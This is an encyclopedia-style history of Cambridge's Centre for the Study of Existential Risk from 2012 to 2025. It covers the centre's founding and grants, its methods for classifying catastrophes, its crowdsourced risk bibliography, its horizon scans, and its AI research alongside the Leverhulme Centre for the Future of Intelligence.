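# Research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012–2025

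## How the centre was founded and first paid for, 2012–2016

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded a research centre at Cambridge University called the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its staff study threats that could cause human extinction or bring down civilisation, and look for ways to make them less likely. CSER's *About us* lists four areas of research: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence (AI), and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

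An existential risk, in the strictest sense, is a risk of human extinction. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* uses the term this way, only for what "threatens the existence of our species". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's first manager, gave the journalist Richard Sergay a wider definition that also includes anything that might "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". Under this definition, a nuclear war with survivors would count if it left the planet too damaged for them to rebuild.

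A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or disruption on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for the 2021 national assessment of British research, notes that an event as deadly as the Black Death would be morally disastrous for everyone living then. If civilisation were permanently thrown off course, later generations would suffer the loss too.

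CSER has never confined itself to risks of extinction or permanent collapse. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of extinction or civilisational collapse, and a collapse need not be permanent. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to Parliament on the centre's behalf, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues grouped global catastrophic and existential risks together as "extreme risks". This loose boundary leaves room for much work on dangers that would probably not kill everyone.

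The founders distinguished more firmly between natural and human-made threats. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in the interview with Sergay that asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes are very rare and no more likely now than in the past. Human power over the planet, however, has changed, beginning with the first nuclear test and continuing with biotechnology, AI and the unsustainable use of resources. He therefore thought a new centre would do best to focus on human-made threats.

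### The founders and their worries

Price and Tallinn met in a taxi. Both were on their way to a conference dinner in Copenhagen in 2011, as Hebden recounts in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), and Price, who was about to take up or had just taken up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, asked his companion what he did these days. Tallinn had helped to create Skype, the internet calling service. He replied that he now spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the risk from AI. In his pessimistic moments, he told Price, he thought himself more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. (Price's essay of January 2013, which CSER put on its website, has a slightly milder version, with the AI accident merely as likely as the diseases.)

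Price knew of such fears, but he had not expected them from someone so successful in the computer industry. Back in Cambridge he spoke to Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had been writing about threats to humanity since *Our Final Century* (2003). The two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture so that all three could meet. The lecture was very probably the talk on "the intelligence stairway" that the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) scheduled for 1 February 2012. When the three met, according to Hebden, they agreed to set up a centre.

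The three founders had slightly different worries. Tallinn's was AI, and he and Price explained why it was a concern when the University of Cambridge announced the plan that November. They argued that biology has already shown that matter can think inside a container the size of a skull. The complexity needed for thought therefore has a ceiling, while the power of computers keeps rising, and it would be irresponsible to assume that machines will never reach that ceiling. The critical point might come when computers can write programs as well as people can, because they could then improve themselves. The mathematician Jack Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. As a comparison, Price pointed to gorillas, which are dying out because humans arrange the environment to suit themselves, without being particularly hostile to gorillas. Neither man claimed to know whether or when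 machines would reach the critical point, and they saw that uncertainty as a reason for research.

Rees was worried about more than AI, and without him CSER might well have begun as an AI centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that Rees was particularly concerned about ever more powerful biological weapons. When the centre's website went live in June 2012, it covered a range of topics that Hebden credits to Rees's influence, including synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), runaway climate change and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate).

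In the University of Cambridge announcement, Price conceded that the subject sounded like science fiction and said that serious people therefore left it alone. He argued that if the risks were real, this neglect was a further danger, and that an 800-year-old university could lend the subject some respectability. He later told Hebden that the founders had chosen eminent advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness". They included Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the philosopher David Chalmers.

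### An announcement before there was a centre

The university announced on 25 November 2012 that the three men had come together "to propose" a centre. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, also wrote of a "proposed" centre, and opened with the question of whether computers could become cleverer than people and take over the world. The university's announcement had also focused on AI, which took up most of the text after a mention of biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change.

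At this point CSER had a website and a growing list of advisers, but no office, research staff or long-term money. After the announcement, Price proposed joint grant applications to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford group under the philosopher Nick Bostrom that was already working on existential risk. FHI had reason to agree, because it regarded a second centre at a major university as a very high priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI, began helping with the Cambridge project in November 2012 and became its part-time acting manager in 2013.

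Tallinn's seed donation paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so that FHI could hire part-time staff to cover for him. It also paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and the writing of grant applications, but was not enough to fund a research team. The university calls the gift "generous" but gives no figure.

The founders housed CSER at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), Cambridge's humanities research centre, which handled its logistics. CRASSH's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an archive of recorded talks, still includes some of the early public events. A humanities centre was a slightly odd host for work on viruses and machine intelligence, but it suited a centre directed by a philosopher.

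CSER first sought money for research in January 2013, when it and FHI applied to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research, for a large five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The application named Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and on what people today owe to future generations. It passed the first two rounds of assessment but did not win funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected to be hiring a full research team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded.

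The council turned down the application in the last round, although CSER reported that reviewers had ranked it highly. The applicants had thought it a long shot from the start, because they were asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. A separate application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also ranked highly but received no grant.

In August 2015, the council that had considered the European bid gave Bostrom, at Oxford, €2 million to study how people should make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats (Oxford Martin School, *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015). The council was therefore willing to fund work on the subject. Perhaps it found one philosopher's project on decision-making easier to judge than a plan for a new science, but the results alone don't show whether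 that was the reason.

### Living on small gifts

The defeat delayed the arrival of CSER's first postdoctoral researcher by about a year and a half, from spring 2014 to September 2015. In the meantime, the centre relied on donations. Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz joined Tallinn as donors. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. CSER planned to spend their gifts over the following year on much the same things as Tallinn's: workshops and lectures, building a network, media work and applications for more funding.

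Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that the centre could not simply draw on the university's funds, as some outsiders supposed it could because of the famous names attached to it. The names could, however, attract people to meetings. The German government's scientific attaché got in touch in October 2013, and a joint meeting on existential risk followed in September 2014, which led to two workshops on biotechnology and research into flu transmission. In January 2015 a monthly seminar series began in Cambridge with a debate on experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible.

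The centre had no researchers at this stage, and most of its activity depended on who was interested and willing to travel. To study a topic of its own choosing, it needed someone to pay for the work. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped a prospective researcher write a proposal on the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles. A climate specialist in Germany was to advise on the science. The funder rejected the proposal, and the post was never created.

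### The grants of 2015

By April 2015 the centre had enough money from grants and individual gifts for three postdoctoral posts. It advertised them under a two-year project, "Towards a science of extreme technological risk". CSER used "extreme technological risk" to mean catastrophic threats created by powerful technology or human activity. CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher* listed a project for philosophers on the ethics of such risks, and others on spotting new dangers early and on responsible innovation. Applicants could instead propose their own project, in up to 1,500 words, on anything that served the centre's aims. This left at least one reader of the advertisement unsure which academic fields the centre had in mind. Price replied that the subfield was still taking shape and that he wanted people who would help to design it.

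Later funding came with more conditions. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), published on 14 July, announced an award that the centre would share with FHI. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, made the grant with funds from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker. The grant was for policy and technical research on machine intelligence, with a focus on what might follow if AI systems overtook people in most fields. To carry out this research, the partners set up a joint Oxford–Cambridge body, the Strategic AI Research Centre, led by Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The announcement did not say how much of the £1 million would go to Cambridge.

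A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation turned CSER into a working research centre. Grant 0128, with Price as its director, was worth $2,744,668 and ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, or about $915,000 a year. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes the grant's purpose as studying how to manage such risks as a class. The researchers would start with a preliminary model of what this requires, try parts of it out, and correct it as they learned. The programme, which became known as Managing Extreme Technological Risks, was also meant to enlarge the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who thought about the problem.

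In the autumn of 2015 CSER advertised four more posts. Unlike the earlier ones, each had a defined job, because the proposal for the Templeton grant had already divided the work into parts. Three were for research, and the fourth was for an academic project manager, who would coordinate the projects, help to raise funds and keep up contacts outside the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the lack of such a person as the centre's biggest bottleneck.

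On 3 December 2015 CSER announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, would fund a new centre on the future of AI with £10 million over ten years. The award was the largest to come out of the group that year and several times the value of the Templeton grant. Staff at CSER and CRASSH had developed the proposal, but the money was for the new centre, not CSER. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) called it "a stand-alone centre".

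The Blavatnik Family Foundation's role in the early funding is less clear. By 2016 CSER was holding a Blavatnik Public Lecture Series, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes later thanked the foundation among the centre's supporters in *Fundraising Success*. How much it gave early on is not public, but lectures cost little compared with salaries.

Sources date the centre's founding differently. The university's case study gives November 2012, while Price counts from June 2012, when the website appeared. Some university pages give 2015, most likely because the centre acquired a staff that year. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that the centre did not yet exist as a physical place. That same month Cambridge began to employ Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had until then been on loan from Oxford. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September, and by the autumn Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's full-time executive director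 and Price was spending half his time as academic director.

### Eight researchers and an end date

In September 2015 the centre had only one researcher, Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google. By August 2016 it had eight, with a couple more to come, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016).

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that most of the grants did not allow the centre to hire people for administration, communications or fundraising, and that CSER was much shorter of such staff than similar organisations. Catherine Rhodes, who joined in January 2016, combined project management with her own research on biotechnology. That summer the centre was still looking for an administrator and another project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh ended his update by apologising to the effective altruism community for keeping in touch so poorly, which he blamed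 on the work of setting up the projects.

A more serious problem was that all the centre's grants had time limits. It had enough money for most of its plans until the middle of 2018, two years away, but unless it won new grants its funding would end altogether that September, when the Templeton grant ran out. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore proposed to stop expanding and look for money that would last beyond 2018, which the centre did find. He also wanted funds without conditions, so that he could organise a workshop at short notice or take on a promising researcher when one appeared. His existing grants were already committed, so he could do little of either.

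In his update, he also wrote that the first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of the leadership, reputation and opportunities that CSER happened to start with. He expected later grants to bring in more people from the sciences and technology. Price was a philosopher, and the bids he could win were for work that philosophers could lead. Nobody had chosen this emphasis by comparing all the threats to humanity and concluding that philosophers were most needed.

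Many university centres begin that way, but it suits CSER's purpose less well. Eight researchers cannot work on everything that might bring down civilisation, so anyone who takes that purpose seriously will want them to work on whatever matters most. This raises the questions of which risks so small a centre should study and who should decide.

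## The case for studying extreme risks together

CSER's founders proposed to study the worst dangers as a single class, in one centre. Their project description, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation published with the 2015 grant, begins with a change in who holds destructive power. People have lived with nuclear weapons for decades, but only governments have managed to build them. Newer technologies might place comparable power "in dangerously few human hands", and AI might take it out of human hands altogether. The founders expected this problem to last because technology would keep getting more powerful.

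The argument that a few people could cause a catastrophe applies well to an engineered virus but poorly to climate change, which billions of people cause together. CSER still put climate change and ecological collapse on its list, so the risks must have something else in common. In its description of the programme, CSER wrote that universities had neglected this class of risks, and that there was a small but real chance of civilisation ending within a century. The people with most to lose would be those not yet born, who have no voice in politics today. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), added another common feature. Societies usually learn to handle disasters by living through them, compensating the victims and rebuilding better, but they can't do this when a disaster leaves little time to react and no second chance.

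This led to what CSER called its hypothesis, that one interdisciplinary centre with strong links to technologists and policymakers would "uncover new insights and approaches". Generalists cannot go as deep as specialists, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if the centre finds things that virologists, climate scientists and arms-control experts would miss when each group works alone.

### The four parts of the first programme

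Managing Extreme Technological Risks had four parts, and none of them was about a particular danger.

The philosopher Simon Beard, now SJ Beard, worked with Dasgupta on how to evaluate extreme risks and how much weight to give future generations. Governments often compare policies by adding up costs and benefits, and they usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. By that method, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction two centuries from now looks almost worthless. The probability of extinction is also hard to estimate, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox debated with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American research group, about how to assess such risks.

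Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in expert judgement, and the conservation biologist William Sutherland worked on horizon scanning, a structured way for experts to identify emerging issues that deserve early attention. Participants from many fields each submit short descriptions of developments that seem to be getting too little notice. They score the whole list privately, which makes it harder for one confident person to sway the group. They then meet to discuss the highest-scoring issues and score those again, and the issues that still score well make the final list. Wintle and Sutherland helped produce the yearly scans of conservation issues for 2016 and 2017, and they also applied the method to bioengineering.

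Wintle worked on the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a related method for getting numerical estimates from experts. Each expert looks into a question and makes an estimate alone. The group then compares and discusses the estimates, each expert privately makes a second one, and the organisers combine the second estimates.

The third part, led by the philosopher of science Adrian Currie, dealt with the culture of science. Extreme risks involve unprecedented events with very little data, and a career in science does not obviously reward people for studying them. Currie and the philosopher Kim Sterelny also wrote a defence of storytelling. Researchers who study the deep past rely on narrative because they cannot rerun it as an experiment, and people studying a catastrophe that has not happened are in a similar position.

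Julius Weitzdörfer, a legal scholar, covered law and governance. The 2018 paper he wrote with Avin, Wintle and others gives an example of what a lawyer could contribute. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting nuclear power. An engineer could explain how the reactors failed, but a lawyer could explain why the regulator had so little reason to be strict.

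The programme's scope is hard to define exactly. CSER's list of related work includes papers on chemical weapons, supervolcanoes and the climate resilience of Korean cities, many of them by people outside the centre. But two of its products come close to being tools for the whole class of extreme risks.

### Sorting catastrophes by how they unfold

Most earlier research on global catastrophe began with a hazard, such as an asteroid, and traced the path from there to mass death. To compare these paths, Avin and colleagues describe every catastrophe by the critical system it breaks, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the safeguards that fail.

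They define a critical system as one that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They arrange these systems in layers, with the upper layers depending on the lower ones. At the bottom are physical conditions and the major chemical cycles, such as those of carbon and water. Above them are cells, organs and organisms, then ecosystems, and at the top human-built systems such as agriculture and health care. Losing an upper layer might not kill everyone directly, but the upper layers keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks.

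The failure of a system, such as a regional crop failure, becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads the damage. Damage can spread through wind and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas. These routes can also combine, as when a virus spreads through airports.

Safeguards can fail because of individuals, the way people deal with one another, institutions, or problems beyond any single institution, such as weak international enforcement.

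A dangerous germ that escapes from a laboratory attacks the human body, so the critical systems at risk include the anatomical ones. It spreads mainly by copying itself, with help from transport networks, air and water. A pandemic that began on a farm would fit the same description, but different safeguards would have failed. The laboratory escape may involve a technician who misjudged the danger, a laboratory with too few staff or the wrong incentives, and outside monitoring too weak to catch either problem. The farm pandemic may go back to a government that spent too little on checking animal health. The two outbreaks could therefore call for quite different policies, even if they looked identical in a hospital.

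Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios in a table by critical system and means of spread: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the sudden end of a project to cool the planet. They left out failed safeguards because including them would have divided each scenario into many smaller ones. The table therefore lacks the part of the scheme that a government would need most when deciding what to fix.

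The table's main result is that a way of producing food without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war. These have very different causes, but each could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. The authors concluded that producing food this way might deserve more attention than it had received. They made the same kind of table for six protective measures, including nuclear disarmament and limits on human contact during a pandemic. They warned that a measure that covers several risks need not come first, because likelihood, effectiveness and cost matter too.

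*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, counts the scenarios in each cell, but those counts also depend on which scenarios were chosen. It uses eight familiar ones, three of which darken the sky, so food was always likely to stand out. The scheme is therefore more convincing as a checklist than as a count. According to the note above the paper's 2024 reprint, much of CSER's later research has used it as a framework.

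### A bibliography with 51 readers and a neural network

A centre that studies all kinds of extreme risk has more to read than it can manage. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes CSER's attempt to share out this work through a project called The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA).

The researchers began in 2017 by searching Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "doomsday". They checked the results against an older bibliography of global risks. If the search had missed a listed publication that was in Scopus, they generally added search terms to catch it.

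Volunteers then read titles and abstracts in random order and marked each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A relevant work had to explicitly address the likelihood, effects or management of a global catastrophe, which the team defined as one causing roughly ten million deaths or more. A paper on the chance of an asteroid killing everybody was relevant, but one on the geology of an ancient impact was not. Anyone could take part, and the team offered co-authorship to everyone who had assessed at least 500 publications by the end of August 2018.

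Finally, the team trained a neural network on these human judgements, using 80% of the labelled abstracts for training and the other 20% for testing. The network used the first 200 words of each abstract to estimate the probability that the publication was relevant. The system now searches for new publications every month and emails those likely to be relevant to the participants. Nothing enters the bibliography until at least one person has assessed it.

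By 31 August 2018 the database held 12,635 publications. Fifty-one people had assessed 10,001 of them, and 2,313 had been marked as relevant by at least one assessor.

The team measured the network's recall, the share of relevant publications it finds, and its precision, the share of its picks that are relevant. Improving one usually worsens the other. On the broadest setting, the network had 96% recall but only 24% precision. A middle setting gave about 75% recall and 33% precision, and on the narrowest setting both figures were about 50%. The broadest setting would have cut the number of unread publications from 2,758 to 1,258 while missing about one relevant work in 25, but somebody would still have had to discard about three quarters of the remaining publications.

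The readers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. At least two people assessed 5,961 of the publications. At least one reader marked 1,722 of these as relevant, but two or more readers did so for only 628. Average agreement on the 1,722 was 56%. The network was therefore trained on judgments from people who disagreed about the boundaries of the field, which limits what its accuracy figures can mean.

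Agreement also varied by type of risk. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and above average for AI, climate change and cosmic disasters, but not for ecosystem failure, geological disasters, and war or terrorism. Shackelford and colleagues warned that the field might neglect risks that seemed less typical of it. They also acknowledged that the typical risks might be bigger, or that their volunteers might not represent researchers in general. Either way, a centre that claims to study all extreme risks has to decide which risks to include, and its own readers found that difficult.

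CSER's *Existential Risk Research Assessment* (TERRA) is a bibliography with monthly updates from June 2019 onwards and a map of the concepts in the literature. The team hoped it would lead to a "Doomsday Database" of evidence on the likelihood and impact of every class of risk, so that researchers could compare the risks directly. They admitted that it was hard to see how to get there from a bibliography, and TERRA has not yet developed beyond one.

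### A Science of Global Risk

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a second round with grant 0367, which ran from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022, according to the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*. Rees replaced Price as project director, and the foundation now described Managing Extreme Technological Risks as a successful pilot.

In 2015 the founders had grouped the dangers mainly because they were alike, but by 2019 the case for studying them together rested more on how they affected one another. The new description has no argument about power in few hands, and the title no longer includes the word "technological". Its examples are pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI, and its main point is that such risks "will not emerge in isolation". This emphasis on interaction made it easier to include environmental risks but harder to define the subject's limits.

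The work had three strands: developing tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them, drawing up practical policy proposals with the people who might use them, and enlarging the community of users in universities, industry, government and civil society. CSER restated its hypothesis to match, now holding that a science of global risk should be open to diverse groups and produce proposals that governments could carry out within the existing policy landscape.

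CSER promised academic papers, policy reports, two books and material for the public. Early in 2020 it reported that it had recruited for three posts on the project and that two of the new staff had started work, but the same report listed the centre's next international conference, "2020 Hindsight", planned for April 2020, as postponed.

Both books appeared after the grant had ended. *The Era of Global Risk*, which Beard edited with several others, came out in 2023, and *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and Tom Hobson, in 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, lists both among the recent books that show the subject's growth. The anthology opens with history, concepts and ethics, and includes a history of the field by Beard and Emile Torres. It also reprints older work, such as the 2018 classification and *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's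 assumptions by Cremer and Kemp (2021). The anthology is therefore better evidence that the field was reviewing its own work than that the second grant produced new findings.

The policy strand is harder to judge. CSER drew on six of its own dealings with policymakers to write a guide for other researchers, with a checklist and advice on skills such as communication and project management. The guide fits the grant's aims, whether or not the grant paid for it.

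### Did the joint approach find anything new?

Producing food without sunlight is the best candidate for a discovery that the separate fields had missed. Volcanologists and nuclear strategists have no particular reason to study each other's subjects, so only someone who looks at both eruptions and nuclear war will see that one remedy might work for both. But CSER was not the first to see this. Avin and colleagues cite a 2015 book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, neither of whom worked at the centre, on feeding everyone after such a disaster. The example supports studying risks together, but CSER's table only made the point clearer.

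In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the whole field and found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They grouped the documents by shared references, since two papers that cite the same sources are probably about similar things. After they removed irrelevant material, ten clusters remained, including AI, climate change, pandemics, and food security and resilience. The food cluster began in 2015 and, unlike most of the others, grew directly out of the field's founding works, so in this case general thinking about catastrophe led to a new line of practical research.

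The same review gives less support to the idea of a single science. All the clusters share some references, but the overlap is sometimes very small. Many papers on other subjects mention global catastrophe only as a point for discussion. Nuclear war does not form a cluster, although people have studied it for as long as they have studied human-made climate change. The search covered only documents that use the field's own terms, so it would miss much of the older work on nuclear weapons. Several of the reviewers, including Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, have worked at CSER, and they too recommend more work across the clusters.

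A specialist could fairly complain that the general approach involves little science, since sorting eight scenarios into a table takes no new measurements. Whether people starve after an eruption depends on how much sunlight it blocks and for how long, which volcanologists and climate modellers have to work out. Generalists may also repeat claims that specialists would question. For example, the 2018 paper presents Easter Island as a clear case of a society that cut down its palms and then ran out of food, an account that many archaeologists dispute.

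The reply is that the tools were never meant to replace the sciences. Avin and colleagues intended their scheme partly as an index of expertise, which a government facing an unfamiliar threat could use to see which disciplines to consult. CSER also brought in researchers with backgrounds in climate change, volcanology and biotechnology for its second programme, which partly corrected the lean towards philosophy that Ó hÉigeartaigh had described in 2016.

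Some questions also belong to no single science. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* argues that work on one risk in isolation can make another worse. Artificially cooling the planet, for instance, would reduce the danger from climate change, but temperatures would rise rapidly if the cooling suddenly stopped. The need to compare such risks seems to be the strongest argument for a joint centre, though it supports having a few generalists among many specialists, whereas CSER began with mostly generalists.

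A recent horizon scan is a good place to look for dangers that fall between fields. Cremades (2026), one of its authors, announced its publication in *One Earth* on 11 November 2026. Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute, a non-profit that works on systemic risks, led it with Sutherland, who had worked on horizon scanning in CSER's first programme. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, by another participant, explains the method. The organisers asked 32 scientists for global issues they thought were going unnoticed, received 96, and kept the 15 that the majority judged most important. To qualify, an issue had to contribute to a risk that could kill about a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems everyone depends on.

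| Rank | Issue |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems |
| 2 | Governments losing the capacity to act |
| 3 | Cascading failures in the global food system |
| 4 | Displacement of people by climate change |
| 5 | Uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans will go on absorbing |
| 6 | Declining ability of societies to work out what is true |
| 7 | More powerful surveillance states |
| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races |
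| 9 | Collapse of truth through generative AI |
| 10 | Collisions between objects in orbit |
| 11 | Collapse of trade after the loss of key hubs |
| 12 | Political radicalisation driven by ecological damage |
| 13 | Heat stress over large areas |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons without adequate oversight |
| 15 | Rapid warming after a sudden end to solar geoengineering |

Many of the 15 items fall between fields. The top item needs people who understand both AI and nuclear strategy, and the twelfth needs ecologists and political scientists. By Cremades's count, five centre on AI and six on climate change, and nearly all depend on whether institutions can respond. CSER's founders had hoped for this sort of result, and it came from an exercise that brought many disciplines together for a short time, without needing a permanent centre.

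However, such a ranking reflects the beliefs of the experts chosen, and a different group might have ranked the issues differently. Another panel might also have merged the sixth and ninth items, which are similar. The scientists made their choices in 2024, more than two years before the paper came out. Cremades notes that several of the issues have since reached the headlines, including autonomous weapons and expanding surveillance. Both were already well known in 2024, so the later headlines are weak evidence that the method can spot dangers early.

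## The case for a separate AI centre, and CSER's own AI research

CSER had promised to study AI alongside other dangers, but the largest grant its staff helped to win went to a separate centre that studies only AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). CFI opened in October 2016 with Price as its director. CSER continued its own AI research, much of it with people who also worked for CFI.

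### From a conference to a centre

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of their field. CSER helped to organise it. An open letter from the conference called for more research on making AI systems safe and useful to society. An attached document listed questions that needed work, such as how automation would affect jobs and how to prove that a program does what its designers intended. Research leaders from around the world signed the letter, probably in part because it was not binding. Price had complained in 2012 that serious people left the subject alone, but that was less true after Puerto Rico. Also in January 2015, Musk put up $10 million for research grants, and the £1 million that CSER shared with FHI came from that programme.

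The plan for CFI built on the Puerto Rico agenda. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the safe long-term development of AI would be at the new centre's core, but that its remit would be broader than CSER's, which he described as catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). CFI would also study nearer-term problems, such as weapons that choose their own targets, and the opportunities AI might bring. Research on opportunities fits awkwardly in a centre for existential risk, and some computer scientists may have hesitated to join an institution whose name implied that their work could end civilisation.

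The funder's wishes also favoured a separate centre. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, the Leverhulme Trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking, capable of creating a step-change in our understanding". A new centre on a young subject fitted that call better than an extension to CSER would have. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped develop the winning proposal.

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, became Price's deputy at CFI. Well-known academics led three partners outside Cambridge: Bostrom at Oxford, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

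The £10 million grant, announced in December 2015, came to only about £1 million a year over ten years, or $1.5 million at the time, for work at four universities. CSER's Templeton grant brought in about $915,000 a year, but CSER's money would run out in 2018, while CFI's would last until about 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this longer funding was one of the most important things about the new centre, because talented people could now expect to make a lasting career in the field. He also hoped to raise longer-lasting funds on top of the grant.

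Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed some of the first projects. One dealt with value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people value, and another with the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons. A third compared different kinds of intelligence and led in 2019 to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI systems attempted tests normally given to animals. CSER would have had trouble presenting this project as research on human extinction. Price later counted ten projects, most involving more than one institution or an outside partner.

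### One AI team in two centres

In the summer of 2016 the two centres had a fairly clear division of labour. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* described CFI as a side project that CSER had "spun off". CSER thought it might hire one more researcher to work on AI policy or milestones in AI progress, but only if it found someone suitable. CFI was about to recruit five researchers in Cambridge for technical safety, policy, philosophy and forecasting. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to raise any further money for AI safety projects under CFI's name.

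Four years later CSER was hiring AI researchers again. CSER's *Four Month Report* (2020) lists three who arrived that summer. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI ethics and policy, moved from CFI. Matthijs Maas, a lawyer, studied how governments could regulate military and other high-stakes uses of AI. John Burden, a computer scientist, joined a project funded by the Future of Life Institute on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

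By the end of that year the two centres were running a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), directed by Ó hÉigeartaigh. Its researchers study how AI might affect society in long-lasting or extreme ways, what could be done about those effects, and how to get governments and companies to do it. AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes early work on pandemics, defence and farming, and a later focus on powerful general-purpose AI systems and the organisations that develop them. This shift brought the programme closer to the subject that CSER was supposed to have kept for itself in 2015.

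The sources don't always make clear which centre employed whom. CSER's *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight* advertises CSER posts in the joint team, which also includes CFI researchers. CFI's *Safety, security and risk* marks Shahar Avin and Burden as CSER staff, but CFI also lists Burden as one of its own senior research fellows. It lists Whittlestone as a senior research fellow until 2021, although CSER had announced her arrival in 2020. The University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh* lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as a member of CFI, and CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* lists him as a research affiliate of CSER, although he was CSER's acting director from 2021 to 2023.

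AI:FAR has relied on separate grants for some of its work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Tallinn and a few other donors on grants, lists $280,000 from him for the programme in its 2024 round. He has also supported other groups doing AI research in Cambridge. In the first round of 2021, the fund recommended $1 million for the research group of David Krueger, a machine-learning specialist at Cambridge, and $145,000 for CSER.

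### Decision theory and the measurement of AI

CSER's first AI research was highly theoretical. Price and Yang Liu, another philosopher, worked on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose between options. An AI system that makes its own plans needs a way to choose, and the standard theories run into difficulties when an agent has to reason about itself. For example, philosophers disagree about whether an agent that is still making up its mind can also estimate the probability that it will choose a particular option. Some think it can't, because an agent that treats its choice as something to predict is no longer deciding. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price argued that supporters and opponents of this view often talk past each other.

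From 2017 Liu, Price and colleagues held meetings on decision theory and the future of AI, first in Cambridge and then in Munich. The meetings gave philosophers and AI researchers a reason to read each other's work, though it is hard to name an AI system that anyone has built differently as a result. Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at CFI, later helped organise workshops on AI safety at major AI conferences, where engineers could come across the subject without looking for it.

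Two papers from 2020 show how the research became more technical. Hernández-Orallo, Avin and others asked whether safety researchers were studying the right kinds of AI. They distinguished between techniques, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), and artefacts, the kinds of system that people build with those techniques. They used a large collection of research papers and media reports to see which safety problems researchers had studied for each kind of AI. They found that safety research focused heavily on a few kinds, and judged that it did too little to anticipate future ones.

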